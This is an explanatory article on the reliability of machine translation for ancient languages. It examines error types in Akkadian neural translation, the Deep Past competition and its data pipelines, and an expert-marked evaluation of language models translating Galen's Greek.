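# Machine translation of ancient texts when few specialists can check it: how errors enter and spread in scholarship

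## Why can so few people check a translation from cuneiform?

In recent years researchers have applied machine translation, or translation by a computer program, to ancient languages, some of which survive in far more texts than their few readers have published. Languages written in cuneiform are the extreme case. Scribes in the ancient Near East wrote cuneiform by pressing a reed stylus into damp clay, from about 3200 BCE to about 80 CE, and used it for some fifteen languages. Most of the surviving text is in Akkadian, a Semitic language with a Babylonian and an Assyrian branch, and Sumerian, which has no known relative. Scholars who read any of these languages are called Assyriologists.

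In *Translating Akkadian to English with neural machine translation* (2023), Gutherz, Gordin and colleagues presented the first neural network that translates Akkadian into English. They intended scholars to work with it and correct its output. Those scholars must be able to check a translation against the original text, not only against other translations. Someone who only compares two English versions can see that they differ but cannot tell which is wrong, and will miss any mistake that both contain.

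### From clay to English

An edition of a tablet normally contains a hand copy of the signs, a transliteration, a translation and a commentary. Gutherz and colleagues illustrate the process with tablet ND.2438. Editors use judgement at every stage, starting with the photograph. Cuneiform signs are dents, which a camera records as shadows. In his 2014 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *How to be an Assyriologist?*, Dominique Charpin warned against thinking a photograph more objective than a drawing, because so much depends on the lighting.

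Not every stroke of the stylus left a mark, so, as Book and Sword's *On Sketching Tablets* (2016) describes, someone copying a tablet by hand must choose between drawing what is visible and drawing what the scribe presumably meant. Some copyists add freely, and a reader without access to the tablet cannot tell what was added. Tablets also crumble, so drawings from before the Second World War can show signs that no longer exist, and the copy is now the only evidence for them.

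The next step is transliteration, writing out the signs in Latin letters, and much of the reading happens here. A cuneiform sign can stand for a syllable or a whole word (a logogram), or it can be a silent label that marks a neighbouring word as, for instance, the name of a god. According to Gutherz and colleagues, the sign UD has more than 17 phonetic and 6 logographic values, and only the context settles which one applies. In a line of omens on tablet K.8737, from the library of the Assyrian king Ashurbanipal, UD appears three times in a row. The correct reading is two words, DADAG, written with two of the signs, and U4, written with one. A reader who took the signs singly, with 23 values for each, would face more than 12,000 combinations and would still miss DADAG.

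Context rules out nearly all of the possible readings, but only for someone who knows what omens of this kind usually say. The transliterator must also decide where words begin and end, since the script has practically no punctuation. In the sixth line of ND.2438, the sign DI means "well-being", but elsewhere it can be the plain syllable *di*, and over the centuries it acquired up to 22 phonetic values. Sometimes even experts cannot find the right value. Identifying a single sign can matter a good deal. At Mari, an ancient city in Syria, Jean-Marie Durand worked out that a rare sign meant salt, which bears on the whole history of the region's nomads, because their herds could not live without it.

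Most tablets are broken, and editors often fill the gaps with conjectures, called restorations, which they print in square brackets. Charpin had a rare chance to test his own. In 1990 he published a letter from Mari whose opening lines were damaged, restored the missing words and proposed three possible senders. Ten years later he found the missing piece. One of his three candidates was the sender, and he had understood the passage as a whole, but he had restored the name Hammurabi where the tablet had a pronoun referring to the king of Babylon. That is a good result for a restoration, and it came from a scholar who knew the archive intimately.

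Translators must also choose their words, as they would with any language. The *šukkallum* was the most important member of a king's entourage, and Charpin finds both "prime minister" and "vizier" misleading. Editors defend such choices in the commentary. The team that publishes the Mari archive made commentary compulsory, and more than once the editors had to change a translation, or even their reading of the signs, when they tried to explain a passage.

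A full check of an English sentence therefore has to go back through every step of this chain. The English may be faithful to a transliteration that is itself wrong, and a checker who reads only the transliteration will miss the error. Programs have the same weakness. The network of Gutherz and colleagues can work from cuneiform characters as well as from transliteration, but an Assyriologist has already identified those characters on the clay, as CSMC's *Can Artificial Intelligence Decipher Cuneiform Tablets?* (2026) points out.

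### Where a checker looks

Three online databases hold much of what a checker needs. The Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative (CDLI), which dates from 1998, catalogues tablets and fragments, and its records sometimes include a photograph, a drawing or a transliteration. The Open Richly Annotated Cuneiform Corpus (ORACC) is a family of editing projects that publish transliterations with translations and glossaries. Gutherz and colleagues took all 8,056 of their training texts from it. The electronic Babylonian Library (eBL), in Munich, includes a collection of fragments called the Fragmentarium, from which Gutherz and colleagues took test material that nobody had yet translated into English.

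Punia, Schenk and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards the First Machine Translation System for Sumerian Transliterations* that CDLI had more than 340,000 records, of which 120,000 had a transcription, 98,000 had an image and 5,000 had a translation. On those figures, fewer than a third of the records include an image that a checker can consult. For the rest, the checker has to find a printed copy or travel to a museum.

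### How many tablets, and how many readers

The usual estimate for surviving cuneiform tablets is half a million. *The Archaeological Distribution of the Cuneiform Corpus* (Rattenborg, Smidt and colleagues, 2023) traces the figure's popularity to the Sumerian scholar Samuel Kramer, who offered it in 1962 as a tentative estimate after a cursory survey. Later work has broadly supported it. Michael Streck, a contributor to *Mitteilungen der Deutschen Orient-Gesellschaft zu Berlin* (Hilgert, Cancik-Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2010), added up the collections that own more than a thousand pieces each and got 533,800. He estimated that 550,000 to 600,000 had been excavated so far. Rattenborg and colleagues instead added up the finds that excavators and scholars had reported from almost 600 sites and got about 430,000, which leaves out pieces of unknown origin.

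So half a million is a reasonable estimate, and probably a little low. It is uncertain for two reasons. First, Streck used the British Museum's own figure of about 130,000 pieces for its collection, but a 2006 memorandum from the museum gave 350,000, which he thought too high. Second, the estimate is a count of inscribed objects, many of which are fragments. Scholars report about 11,000 pieces from the Syrian city of Ebla, for example, and many of those will turn out to be parts of the same tablets.

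The evidence for the number of readers is much weaker. Language Log's *AI for Akkadian* reproduces a June 2023 *Times of Israel* article that refers to "only a few hundred experts around the world" without naming a source. The best hard figure is for France, which has one of the oldest traditions in the field. Charpin counted fewer than 20 Assyriologists with permanent posts there in 2014. A few hundred worldwide is plausible on that basis, but it is a guess. If there were 300, half a million objects would come to nearly 1,700 each. Universities also can't train more specialists quickly. Charpin noted that German and British universities expect a future Assyriologist to study at least Hebrew and Arabic as well.

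The number of translations that can be checked depends on how fast specialists work as well as how many there are. Excavators found some 20,000 tablets and fragments in the palace at Mari between 1934 and 1938, and in 2014 more than a third of the archive still lacked an edition. Each new text was taking longer to place, because it had to be related to more than 10,000 already edited. Charpin and his colleagues had expected the work to speed up as their knowledge grew. Checking a translation should be quicker than making an edition, but specialists still can't check every line of every text. In 2017 CDLI's *Machine assisted translation of cuneiform texts* judged that annotation methods relying on people looked impractical for large, varied corpora because of the time needed to verify each line.

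A third figure, 2.2%, is often cited as the measure of the backlog. It comes from Punia and colleagues, who counted 72,000 transcribed texts from the Third Dynasty of Ur (Ur III), a Sumerian-writing state of the 21st century BCE, and found translations for 1,573. The count is reliable, but it doesn't show how many of the texts a specialist has read, because most are short administrative records, which Assyriologists normally work with in transliteration without writing out a translation. *Evaluating the Performance of Transformers in Translating Low-Resource Languages through Akkadian* (Jones and Mitkov, 2025) cites the figure as a "stark bottleneck" when introducing a study of Akkadian, although the Ur III records are in Sumerian.

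Because specialists often leave texts untranslated, the texts whose machine translation would be most useful to historians and economists have the fewest human translations to compare the output with.

### Why one specialist cannot always replace another

The few hundred people who read cuneiform cannot each check every tablet, because the texts differ in language and period. Streck's survey lists about 90,300 Sumerian administrative texts from Ur III, 22,300 texts in Old Assyrian, 45,000 in Old Babylonian and 47,500 in the Babylonian of the first millennium BCE. More than a thousand years separate the earliest of these groups from the latest, and sign shapes, grammar and spelling changed over that time. Gutherz and colleagues trained their network mostly on Neo-Assyrian texts, from the first millennium BCE, and note that Old Babylonian differs from these in language and orthography, differences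 that human readers also have to deal with.

The skills needed to read cuneiform vary by genre as well as by period. Omens use logograms heavily, and many of their sentences contain nothing else, so a scholar used to words spelled out in syllables has to learn what amounts to another way of writing. Letters look easier, but Charpin considered their apparent familiarity the real danger because it can lead modern readers to assume too much.

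Even transliteration conventions change. Gebhard Selz, another contributor to Hilgert and colleagues, observed that someone who learned Sumerian from editions only a few decades old may be unable to follow a current one, because scholars have since replaced the sound values of well-known signs. He also saw the branches of the field growing apart.

These are differences of degree. Assyriologists traditionally read texts of all periods and genres. Charpin, who trained that way, held that discoveries often come from combining them, though he called further specialisation inevitable. A reader of Neo-Assyrian letters would probably notice a missing clause in a translation of an Old Babylonian contract, but might well overlook a wrong legal term. Nobody seems to have counted how many people could check a given tablet in full, but it must often be a small fraction of the few hundred.

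### What checking leaves behind

Suppose that a machine translates N texts and gets a share e of them wrong. Specialists check H of the texts, picked at random, and notice a share d of the faulty ones they meet. They will meet H × e faulty texts and catch H × e × d. The number of wrong texts still in circulation is then

N e − H e d

Residual error is the error that remains after checking. If a machine translates 10,000 texts and gets 20% of them wrong, it produces 2,000 wrong translations. If specialists then check 500 of the texts, they will see about 100 of the wrong translations. If they catch 90% of those, 1,910 remain. These numbers are only illustrative.

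Now let the output grow while the specialists go on checking 500 texts.

| Texts translated | Wrong | Caught | Remaining | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 1,910 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 90 | 19,910 | 0.45% |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 99,910 | 0.09% |

The number of errors caught stays at 90 because it equals H e d, which does not depend on N. Greater care makes little difference, since even with perfect detection the specialists would catch only 100. Doubling the number of specialists would raise the total to 180, but training them would take years. Specialists who could guess where the errors are would catch more than they would with a random sample, and the better their guesses, the more they would catch.

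A more accurate machine helps only if its error rate falls as fast as its output rises. If the rate falls from 20% to 2% but the number of texts translated rises from 10,000 to 100,000, 2,000 translations are still wrong. The specialists now spend nearly all their time confirming correct translations. They catch 9 errors and miss 1,991, slightly more than before.

The totals also don't show how the errors are distributed. In the first example, 10 of the 500 checked translations are still wrong (2%), as are 1,900 of the 9,500 unchecked ones (20%). A checked translation is therefore a tenth as likely to be wrong, but readers can use that fact only if they know which translations were checked. If all 10,000 are mixed together unmarked, readers face an error rate of 19.1%, close to the 20% they would face if nobody had checked any.

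## What mistakes do machines make when they translate Akkadian?

The most detailed evidence about errors in machine-translated Akkadian dates from 2023 and concerns a network built by Gutherz and colleagues. They trained the network, which is small by today's standards, only on Akkadian texts and their English translations. A specialist compared its output with the original and recorded the errors. Later systems score higher on automatic tests, but their builders have not reported doing a similar check.

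### The verdicts on the 2023 network

Of the 8,056 training texts, 7,327 were Neo-Assyrian. Almost 3,000 were royal inscriptions and another 2,003 were administrative letters. Only 122 were in Old Assyrian, the language of a much earlier community of merchants.

The team split these texts into 56,160 "sentences". ORACC does not divide its texts into sentences, so these units generally followed the lines of the tablet and could be one word or several phrases. Translators who write natural English move words across line breaks, so some lines were paired with English that belonged to a neighbouring line, or lacked English that they needed. A network trained on such pairs will sometimes omit or add material in its translations.

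One version of the network translated from transliteration and the other from cuneiform characters, which the team regenerated from the transliterations with a conversion tool. A specialist sorted samples of the output into three classes. "Proper" translations were fluent, matched the source and were good enough to refine, though they could still contain mistakes. "Improper" translations were neither fluent nor faithful. Hallucinations were fluent, but their meaning did not come from the source text.

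| Test | Starting from | Proper | Hallucinated | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 sampled sentences | Transliteration | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| 24 sampled sentences | Cuneiform | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 sentences from published texts | Transliteration | 16 | 12 | 22 |
| The same 50 sentences | Cuneiform | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| 5 whole texts | Transliteration | 1 | not counted separately | 4 |
| The same 5 texts | Cuneiform | 2 | not counted separately | 3 |

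The counts for the 50 sentences in cuneiform add up to 54, so either some sentences count twice or one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, the specialist never found even half of the output usable.

The improper translations are probably less harmful than the hallucinations, which read well and so are harder to notice. Many of the improper translations repeated the same phrase over and over, which anyone can see is a mistake.

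The version that translates from cuneiform hallucinated in 18 of the 50 sentences, compared with 12 for the version that translates from transliteration. Gutherz and colleagues attribute the difference to the many possible values of each cuneiform sign, since in a transliteration someone has already chosen one.

Yet the two versions had almost the same BLEU score, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Translations from cuneiform scored 36.5 and those from transliteration scored 37.5. Gutherz and colleagues concluded from these scores that machine translation could do without the transliteration step, but their own specialist's counts are a reason to keep it, at least for a network of this kind.

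They also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which are errors that use something in the source, from extrinsic ones, which ignore it. In one of the sampled sentences, only the word "house" had any basis in the Akkadian, so the rest was extrinsic. The distinction is useful to a checker because a specialist can explain an error that starts from a particular sign and then look for it in other texts, while a pure invention could turn up anywhere.

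The paper does not apply the distinction consistently. The network translated *pa-ra-si*, "to decide", as "the face". The team labelled this error extrinsic, but suggested that it came from the first sign, PA, which also appears in a common phrase meaning "in his presence", literally "in his face". That explanation makes the error look intrinsic by their own definition.

### Three errors, and who could notice them

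The best-known error is a lost negation. The source line, in transliteration, is *UD 21-KAM2 LUGAL ina E2-DINGIR E2-DINGIR la ur-rad*. The human translator wrote that the king "does not go down to the House of God" on the 21st day. The machine left out *la* ("not") and translated the verb as "goes down".

Nobody could detect this error from the English alone, because the sentence is grammatical and kings did visit temples. A historian who knew the ritual calendar might suspect a mistake, but would still need the Akkadian to be sure. A specialist with the transliteration would see the error immediately from the word *la*. Gutherz and colleagues used the example to argue that experts must check even "proper" translations. The translations counted as "proper" in the table above were therefore not always faithful to the tablet.

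They did not explain why the negation disappeared, but they said the doubled word for "House of God" must be a mistake from cleaning the data. ZME Science, reporting on the paper, conflated the two errors and attributed the missing "not" to data cleaning.

In another sentence the Akkadian had *an-na-ku*, "lead", and the network wrote "I". Scribes could spell the pronoun the same way, and the network may have produced it because it is much more common in Akkadian texts than the word for the metal. If the text gives a weight of lead, a reader of English will see that "I" makes no sense, but won't know the right word. In a broken passage with little context, the reader could easily miss the error. The paper also labels this error extrinsic, although the wrong word plainly comes from the signs.

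In the third case, the network added the word "variant" to its translation of an omen, though nothing in the Akkadian corresponds to it. Editors write "variant" when another copy of a text has a different reading, and the word appeared often in the translations the network was trained on. The specialist still counted this translation as proper. Someone reading only the English would have no reason to doubt the word, and might well conclude that somebody had compared the text with a second manuscript. Of the three errors, a reader without Akkadian has a fair chance of noticing only the "I", and only in the right context.

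Omissions are just as hard to see, because someone reading only the English can't tell that a clause is missing. Some long sentences came out considerably shorter than the human version, and in a few cases the network left almost everything untranslated. Akkadian personal names are often whole sentences, and the network frequently failed to recognise them as names.

These mistakes are harder to notice because the network reproduced the style of the genre almost every time, even when the content was wrong. Its translation of an astrological omen contained vocabulary from extispicy, the inspection of a sacrificed animal's entrails, but still looked like an omen. Scholars can use this imitation of style to tell what sort of text an untranslated tablet contains, and Gutherz and colleagues regarded it as an important achievement for that reason. But non-specialists tend to judge a translation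 by whether it sounds right for its genre, which is a poor test of whether the network translated the content correctly.

When the machine's translation differs from the published one, the machine is occasionally right. In one sentence, the network correctly translated the sign for the number 1 as "if", which the human translator had not done.

### How far to trust the verdicts

One person judged all the samples, so there is no way to know how often a second specialist would have disagreed. Distinguishing "proper" from "improper" takes judgement, as the case of "variant" shows.

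The sampling is also unclear. Gutherz and colleagues wrote that they sampled the 32 sentences randomly, but also that they selected them for salient features such as accuracy and the diversity of errors, which would not be random. If they picked sentences to illustrate a range of errors, then 14 out of 32 is not an estimate of how often the network succeeds. Even with a random sample, the estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 61%.

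A more serious problem is how the team separated training material from test material. They made sure that no text appeared twice, cut the texts into sentences, and randomly assigned 90% of the sentences to training. A tablet with 20 lines would on average have 18 of them in the training set and one in the test set. The network was therefore tested on lines from tablets it had mostly seen already, and these lines had the same names and subject, and often the same phrases, as the lines it was trained on.

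There are signs that this raised the scores. As a baseline, the team used a translation memory, a program that stores translated sentences and looks up the nearest match. It can't translate anything new, yet it scored 23.5 BLEU on transliteration, well over half of the network's 37.5. Jones and Mitkov, who trained several newer models on a larger cuneiform collection, acknowledged that near-identical phrases appeared in both their training and test data and inflated their scores too. This overlap does less harm to comparisons between two systems than to claims about how well either would translate a newly excavated tablet.

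The 50-sentence and five-text tests come closer to that situation. The share of proper translations from transliteration fell from 44% to 32% in the first and to one text in five in the second. Both samples are small, and the drop from 44% to 32% could be chance.

The errors in the whole texts also came partly from how the texts were entered. The team entered each of two legal documents as one long sentence, and the network got only the opening phrase right. When they split one of the documents into its 19 lines, it translated 14 correctly. The advice to translate line by line therefore seems sound for this network, but context determines the reading of many signs, and a single line provides little of it.

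The paper's more precise claims about length are harder to use because they contradict each other. It gives the median sentence length as 118 characters, but also reports that only 3,723 of the 56,160 sentences were longer than 50 characters.

Finally, the team included editors' restorations in the training data, so the network learned from conjectures as if they were the words on the tablet.

### The Deep Past Challenge

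The largest effort since 2023 to improve on these results has been a competition that ran on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, from December 2025 to March 2026. The Deep Past Initiative (2025), a non-profit whose founders include historians of the ancient Near East, offered $50,000 for the best system for translating Old Assyrian business records. These are the letters, loans and contracts of merchants from the city of Assur, who traded with Anatolia about 4,000 years ago. According to *Decoding Bronze Age Paperwork*, an account by a member of a team that won a silver medal, nearly 23,000 of these tablets survive and half have never been translated.

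The fullest comparison of the entries is *Deep Past Challenge*, an article from the company Jovyan AI. An AI agent wrote most of it, so its figures are second-hand, but they agree with the participants' accounts where the two overlap. The organisers supplied 1,561 pairs of transliterations and English translations, which is very few for training a translation model. More than 40% of the transliterations had gaps where the tablet was damaged. Each pair covered a whole document, while the hidden test used single sentences.

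The organisers also released 216,602 pages of text that software had extracted from 952 scanned publications. About one page in seven contained Akkadian. The pages included thousands of translations by specialists, mixed with commentary, footnotes and scanning errors. Much of the work in the competition was separating the translations from the rest.

Language models did most of that work. According to the silver medallist's account, Google's Gemini read images of the pages and separated transliteration from translation and commentary. It then matched lines to sentences and put the Turkish and German translations into English. For each tablet, the medallist also gave Gemini similar examples from the official training set so that its English would follow the organisers' wording.

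The participant found misread headings, duplicated translations and commentary mixed into the translations. A careful person can see these faults without reading Akkadian. A Turkish clause that Gemini had mistranslated would be much harder to spot, particularly since the prompt encouraged it to write like the organisers. The next model was trained on English that nobody had vouched for, although an Assyriologist had vouched for the Turkish.

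The leading teams all did something similar, and most of them went further:

- The winners, DataTech Club, replaced the official training set with about 34,000 pairs of their own, extracted from the scans. They added translations that language models had produced for texts in a database, and invented examples to cover missing vocabulary.
- The runner-up, KE WU, collected about 60,000 pairs from 149 publications in English, Turkish, French and German. A further step that used a language model to generate new material made the data noisier, and KE WU dropped it.
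- The third-placed team wrote exercises for its model: vocabulary and grammar drills, contracts with blanks to fill in, and contrasting personal names. Its own notes, *What Makes the Data Pipeline Distinctive?*, confirm that language models generated part of this and fixed rules the rest. Another page of the notes, *How Does This Repo Reproduce the Solution?*, lists the drills alongside the prompts for extracting text from each source.
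- The fifth-placed team trained one model to translate into English and another to translate back into Akkadian, and used each to make training pairs for the other.

Invented training text can be useful. A drill built from a real dictionary entry can teach a correct fact, and the third-placed team found that its drills raised the score. But the competition judged translations only by that score, so if a drill taught a wrong meaning that the test sentences didn't cover, nothing in the competition would have revealed it.

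DataTech Club won with 43.2, and the next four teams finished between 40.8 and 41.0. These scores combine BLEU with chrF++, a related score that also counts shared strings of characters, so they are not percentages of correct sentences. In the reference translation for one example from *Deep Past Challenge*, a man named Itūr-ilī received one textile of ordinary quality. "He has received one ordinary textile" scores 32.2, although it omits the man's name. A clumsy version that keeps the name and every other detail, but in a scrambled order, scores only 21.0, even though it is better for someone studying who traded with whom.

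These systems seem to fail most often on names. According to the silver medallist, the organisers told competitors that many otherwise reasonable translations failed because the model had mangled, dropped or invented a name. Editors spell the same name in different ways, and a model has no context for guessing a name it hasn't seen. The organisers supplied a list of attested spellings. KE WU tried correcting names from a dictionary but found no consistent improvement.

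Several teams reduced hallucination by generating multiple translations of each sentence and keeping the one most similar to the others. This removes an invention that appears in only one translation, but not a mistake that all of them share, such as mistaking a rare word for a common one with the same spelling.

It isn't clear whether a specialist has judged the winning translations. An automatic score decided the ranking, and neither Jovyan AI's article nor the third-placed team's notes mentions an Assyriologist reading the output. The organisers have the expertise to review the translations, and may have done so already or be doing so now. Until a review appears, we don't know what share of the winner's sentences would count as proper by the 2023 standard, or how many contain a reversed negation.

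### TabletCraft

The highest published score for Akkadian, a BLEU score of 49.1 in *TabletCraft* (Wang, 2026), has the same limitation. Gutherz and colleagues' network scored 37.5. Wang used ByT5, as did most of the leading Deep Past teams. This model processes text one byte at a time, so it handles accents, subscripts and unfamiliar spellings well. About 50,000 of Wang's 58,000 training sentences and all 2,812 test sentences came from the 2023 collection. Most of the test sentences were from Neo-Assyrian royal inscriptions.

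The gain of nearly 12 points is probably real, although the two systems were tested on different portions of the collection and Wang advises caution about such comparisons. No specialist evaluated the translations, so we don't know what the gain means for a reader. Wang also didn't test the system on Old Assyrian.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of test matters. Wang also reported a chrF++ score of 63.1. The Deep Past formula, the square root of the product of the BLEU and chrF++ scores, gives Wang about 55.7. The Deep Past winners scored 43.2 with eleven models, each a larger version of the ByT5 that Wang used. Wang's higher score probably reflects an easier test rather than a better model. Wang tested on repetitive inscriptions from a collection that the model had mostly seen, while the Deep Past teams had to translate business records whose names and translators' habits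 were often new to their models.

TabletCraft also translates from English into Akkadian and draws the result as a clay tablet, mainly for students and museum visitors. Wang intends Assyriologists to use it for drafts that they correct sign by sign. The program attaches a confidence score to its output and shows only a transliteration when the score is low. The score could help specialists find the translations that most need checking, but only if wrong translations get low scores, and Wang reports no test of whether they do.

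### Is it the genre or the dialect?

Wang argues that the genre of a text affects the quality of a translation more than its dialect does. This is plausible because royal inscriptions repeat the king's titles and the names of his gods in nearly the same words, so a thousand of them in a model's training data will contain most of the wording of the next one. An Old Assyrian merchant, by contrast, wrote to a partner who knew the business, and left out what the partner already knew. A model can get the grammar of such a letter right without identifying what the two men were discussing. In its description of a translation task, the Digital Pasts Lab, a research group that organises competitions on cuneiform, gives the general rule that the more formulaic the genre, the more accurate the translation.

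There is less direct evidence than Wang suggests. Wang cites a 2025 competition as having confirmed that systems trained on royal inscriptions do much worse on commercial letters. But Gordin, Sahala and colleagues, who ran that competition (*EvaCun 2025 Shared Task*, 2025), did not include translation. Teams had to find the dictionary form of each word and guess words that the organisers had hidden. Translation was the task in the Digital Pasts Lab's 2023 edition.

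In the specialist's 2023 verdicts, omens did best among the five whole texts, which fits the rule about formulaic genres. The legal documents are also formulaic, but they failed until the team split one into lines. Both versions of the network failed on the two Old Babylonian sentences among the 50. Two sentences are too few to show that dialect matters less than genre.

The effects of genre and period are hard to separate because the large collections differ in both. Most of the Neo-Assyrian training material is royal or official, and most of the Old Assyrian material is commercial. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would train a model on inscriptions from one period and compare its results on letters from that period with its results on inscriptions from another.

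The 2025 competition is still informative about translation because it measured how machines handle rare words. Gordin and colleagues divided their material by tablet, so no tablet supplied both training and test words. The best system found the right dictionary form for 94% of all words, 97% of words that had appeared in training, and 72% of words that had not.

A simple look-up table that always gave the most common dictionary form for a spelling was right 83% of the time. This helps to explain errors like "I" for "lead". A system that chooses the most common reading will score well overall, but it will be wrong whenever the scribe meant the rarer word, which in a business letter may be the name of the commodity.

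Guessing hidden words was much harder. The one team that entered got 21% right overall and 3% for words absent from the training data. These figures somewhat understate how well its system did, because only the exact original word counted and specialists themselves often disagree about how to fill a gap. Even so, a machine that can't predict a missing word from its surroundings has little basis for a translation that depends on a damaged passage.

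### General language models

All the systems described so far were built or adapted for Akkadian. Many people will instead paste a transliteration into a general chatbot, and there is much less evidence about the mistakes this produces. The silver medallist in the Deep Past Challenge began by trying Gemma and Qwen, two families of freely available models, without adapting them. The English was fluent and looked right at first, but the models had added merchants, cities and goods that weren't in the source. They also sometimes replaced a name on the tablet with another that sounded equally Assyrian. The participant later trained a version of Qwen on the extracted translations and got better scores from it than from ByT5, but didn't report how many names were invented before or after the training.

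In the 2025 competition, one team gave a language model a few examples and asked it for the dictionary forms. The model got 31% of the words right, far fewer than the look-up table did.

Both results are out of date, because the strongest general models have improved greatly since then. A model of late 2026 may well make fewer mistakes in Akkadian than any of the specialised systems, but no published study seems to have tested one on cuneiform translation with a specialist checking the output. Zhou and Anderson (2026), in *What Transfers Across Cuneiform?*, studied the narrower problem of finding where words begin and end in an unbroken row of signs. Simple statistical methods did this almost perfectly for Akkadian, so word boundaries are probably not what makes translation difficult.

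For the general models, the best evidence on ancient languages comes from Greek. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had specialists mark errors in translations of the physician Galen. They describe this as the first systematic study, in any ancient language, to have experts judge a language model's translations directly instead of comparing them with an existing translation.

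## How well do language models translate Greek and Pali when every passage is marked?

The physician Galen of Pergamum (about 129–216 CE) wrote roughly a tenth of the Greek literature known from before 350 CE, and parts of his work have never been translated into English. Zainaldin and colleagues tested language models on ten passages from *On Mixtures*, which sets out his theory of the qualities of living bodies, and ten from *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a recipe book of plasters and ointments. *On Mixtures* has two recent English translations, which the models might have seen during training. The recipe book has never been translated into English, so they could not have seen an English version of it.

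The passages average about 220 Greek words and come from evenly spaced points in each work, so the team did not pick them for difficulty. Three 2025 models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) translated each passage once. In the prompt, the team asked for scholarly precision but did not mention Galen or medicine.

The team then shuffled the 60 translations and hid which model had produced each one. At least two specialists compared each translation with the Greek, marked its errors, and met to settle their disagreements. This makes the results more reliable than those for the 2023 Akkadian network, which had a single judge. But the published marks are the ones the specialists agreed on, so they don't show how often the specialists disagreed at first.

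### How the score works

The marking scheme adapts Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework for classifying translation errors. A minor error costs 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Neutral remarks cost nothing. The score is

100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) ÷ words

The published error counts match the published scores only if "words" means words in the English translation and scores cannot go below 0. *LQM* (2026), a marking scheme with the same weights, includes both conditions in its formula.

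A hypothetical 300-word translation with four minor errors, two major errors and one critical error would receive 4 + 10 + 25 = 39 penalty points, or 13 per 100 words, for a score of 87. Without the critical error, it would score 95.3.

Zainaldin and colleagues counted a score of 95 or more as a high pass, meaning that a reader can grasp Galen's main claims. A score from 87 up to 95 is a low pass, meaning that the translation conveys the gist but might mislead on points of substance. Anything lower fails. The invented translation barely passes, despite its critical error. The team set these boundaries after looking at how the scores were distributed, so the pass rates depend more on the team's judgment than the error counts do.

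### What the specialists found

| Work | Model | Mean score | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures* | GPT-5 | 92.3 | 4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 1 |
| | All three | 95.2 | 5 |
| *Composition of Drugs* | GPT-5 | 74.9 | 24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.2 | 18 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 15 |
| | All three | 79.9 | 57 |

The models made almost the same number of minor errors on both works, 103 on *On Mixtures* and 105 on the recipe book, but the number of serious errors differed. Terminology accounted for 44% of the errors on *On Mixtures* and 75% on the recipe book. Of the 57 critical errors on the recipe book, 20 involved minerals, 15 involved plants and 7 involved the properties of drugs.

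Every model did badly on two passages about drugs. On one, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0, Claude made nine and scored 21.8, and Gemini made four and scored 65.8. On the other, the scores ranged from 25.2 to 54.2. The translations of these two passages contain 43 of the 57 critical errors. Without them, the recipe book's average score is 91.4, less than four points below that of *On Mixtures*.

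Specialists can't identify some of the substances either. *Chalkitis* was a copper compound, but scholars do not agree which. More worryingly, the models also failed on words that give a specialist little trouble, such as *elelisphakos*, the herb sage. They mistranslated such words or respelled the Greek in Latin letters, which leaves an English reader without the meaning. The line between hard and easy terms is not always clear. The paper gives *melanthion*, a plant name, as an example both of terms that are hard to match with modern English and of terms with an unambiguous equivalent.

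Only 9 of the 435 errors were omissions. The team did not count hallucinations separately, because they saw no practical way to tell an invention from a bad misreading, and any invention would already be counted as an error of terminology or meaning. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the hallucination counts for the 2023 Akkadian network.

The scores also depend on the weight given to critical errors, and 25 points is only one convention. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives the MQM weight as 10, while *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the critical level because its definition tends to depend on the context. A rough recalculation from the published error counts, with 10 points instead of 25, raises the recipe book's average from 79.9 to about 89 and narrows the gap between the two works from 15 points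 to about 7. The number of critical errors doesn't depend on the weight, so it is more informative than the scores.

None of the 60 translations was by a human, so nobody knows whether the published translators of *On Mixtures* would have scored higher or lower than 95.2 under the same marking. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest a blind comparison of human and machine translations as a next step.

### When one critical error is enough to fail

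By score alone, 19 of the 30 translations from the recipe book passed (63.3%). Only 13 passed (43.3%) under the team's stricter rule, which fails any translation with a critical error regardless of its score. The six that dropped out had one critical error each and had scored between 88.3 and 90.5. The stricter rule lowered the pass rate less for *On Mixtures*, from 96.7% to 86.7%.

The two rules disagree because the score is an average over the whole passage. In a 300-word translation, one critical error lowers the score by 8.3 points, so an otherwise perfect translation scores 91.7 and passes comfortably.

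That may be the right verdict for a specialist, who will notice the wrong mineral when comparing the draft with the original Greek, correct it and keep the rest. A reader without Greek knows at most that one of the ingredients may be wrong, but not which one, and so has reason to doubt them all. This reader needs to know whether the passage contains any critical error. The team therefore recommends the strict rule for people who can't check a translation and thinks the lenient one may suit those who can.

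Switching models would often not have helped. In five of the ten passages from the recipe book, all three models made at least one critical error. One of these passages had an average score of 89.5, so the errors were hard to detect from its scores.

A drawback of the strict rule is that its results depend on passage length, because a longer passage has more room for a critical error. If the team had cut the same translations into single sentences, most of the sentences would have passed.

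### How far rare words explain the failures

Zainaldin and colleagues attribute the worst failures to rare vocabulary, and they titled an earlier version of their study *Terminology Rarity Predicts Catastrophic Failure in LLM Translation of Low-Resource Ancient Languages* (2026). They counted a word as rare if its dictionary form occurred fewer than 50 times in Diorisis, a ten-million-word collection of mainly literary Greek. Rare words made up 14% of the average passage from *On Mixtures* and 23.5% of the average passage from the recipe book. In the two passages that every model failed on, they made up 40% and 43%.

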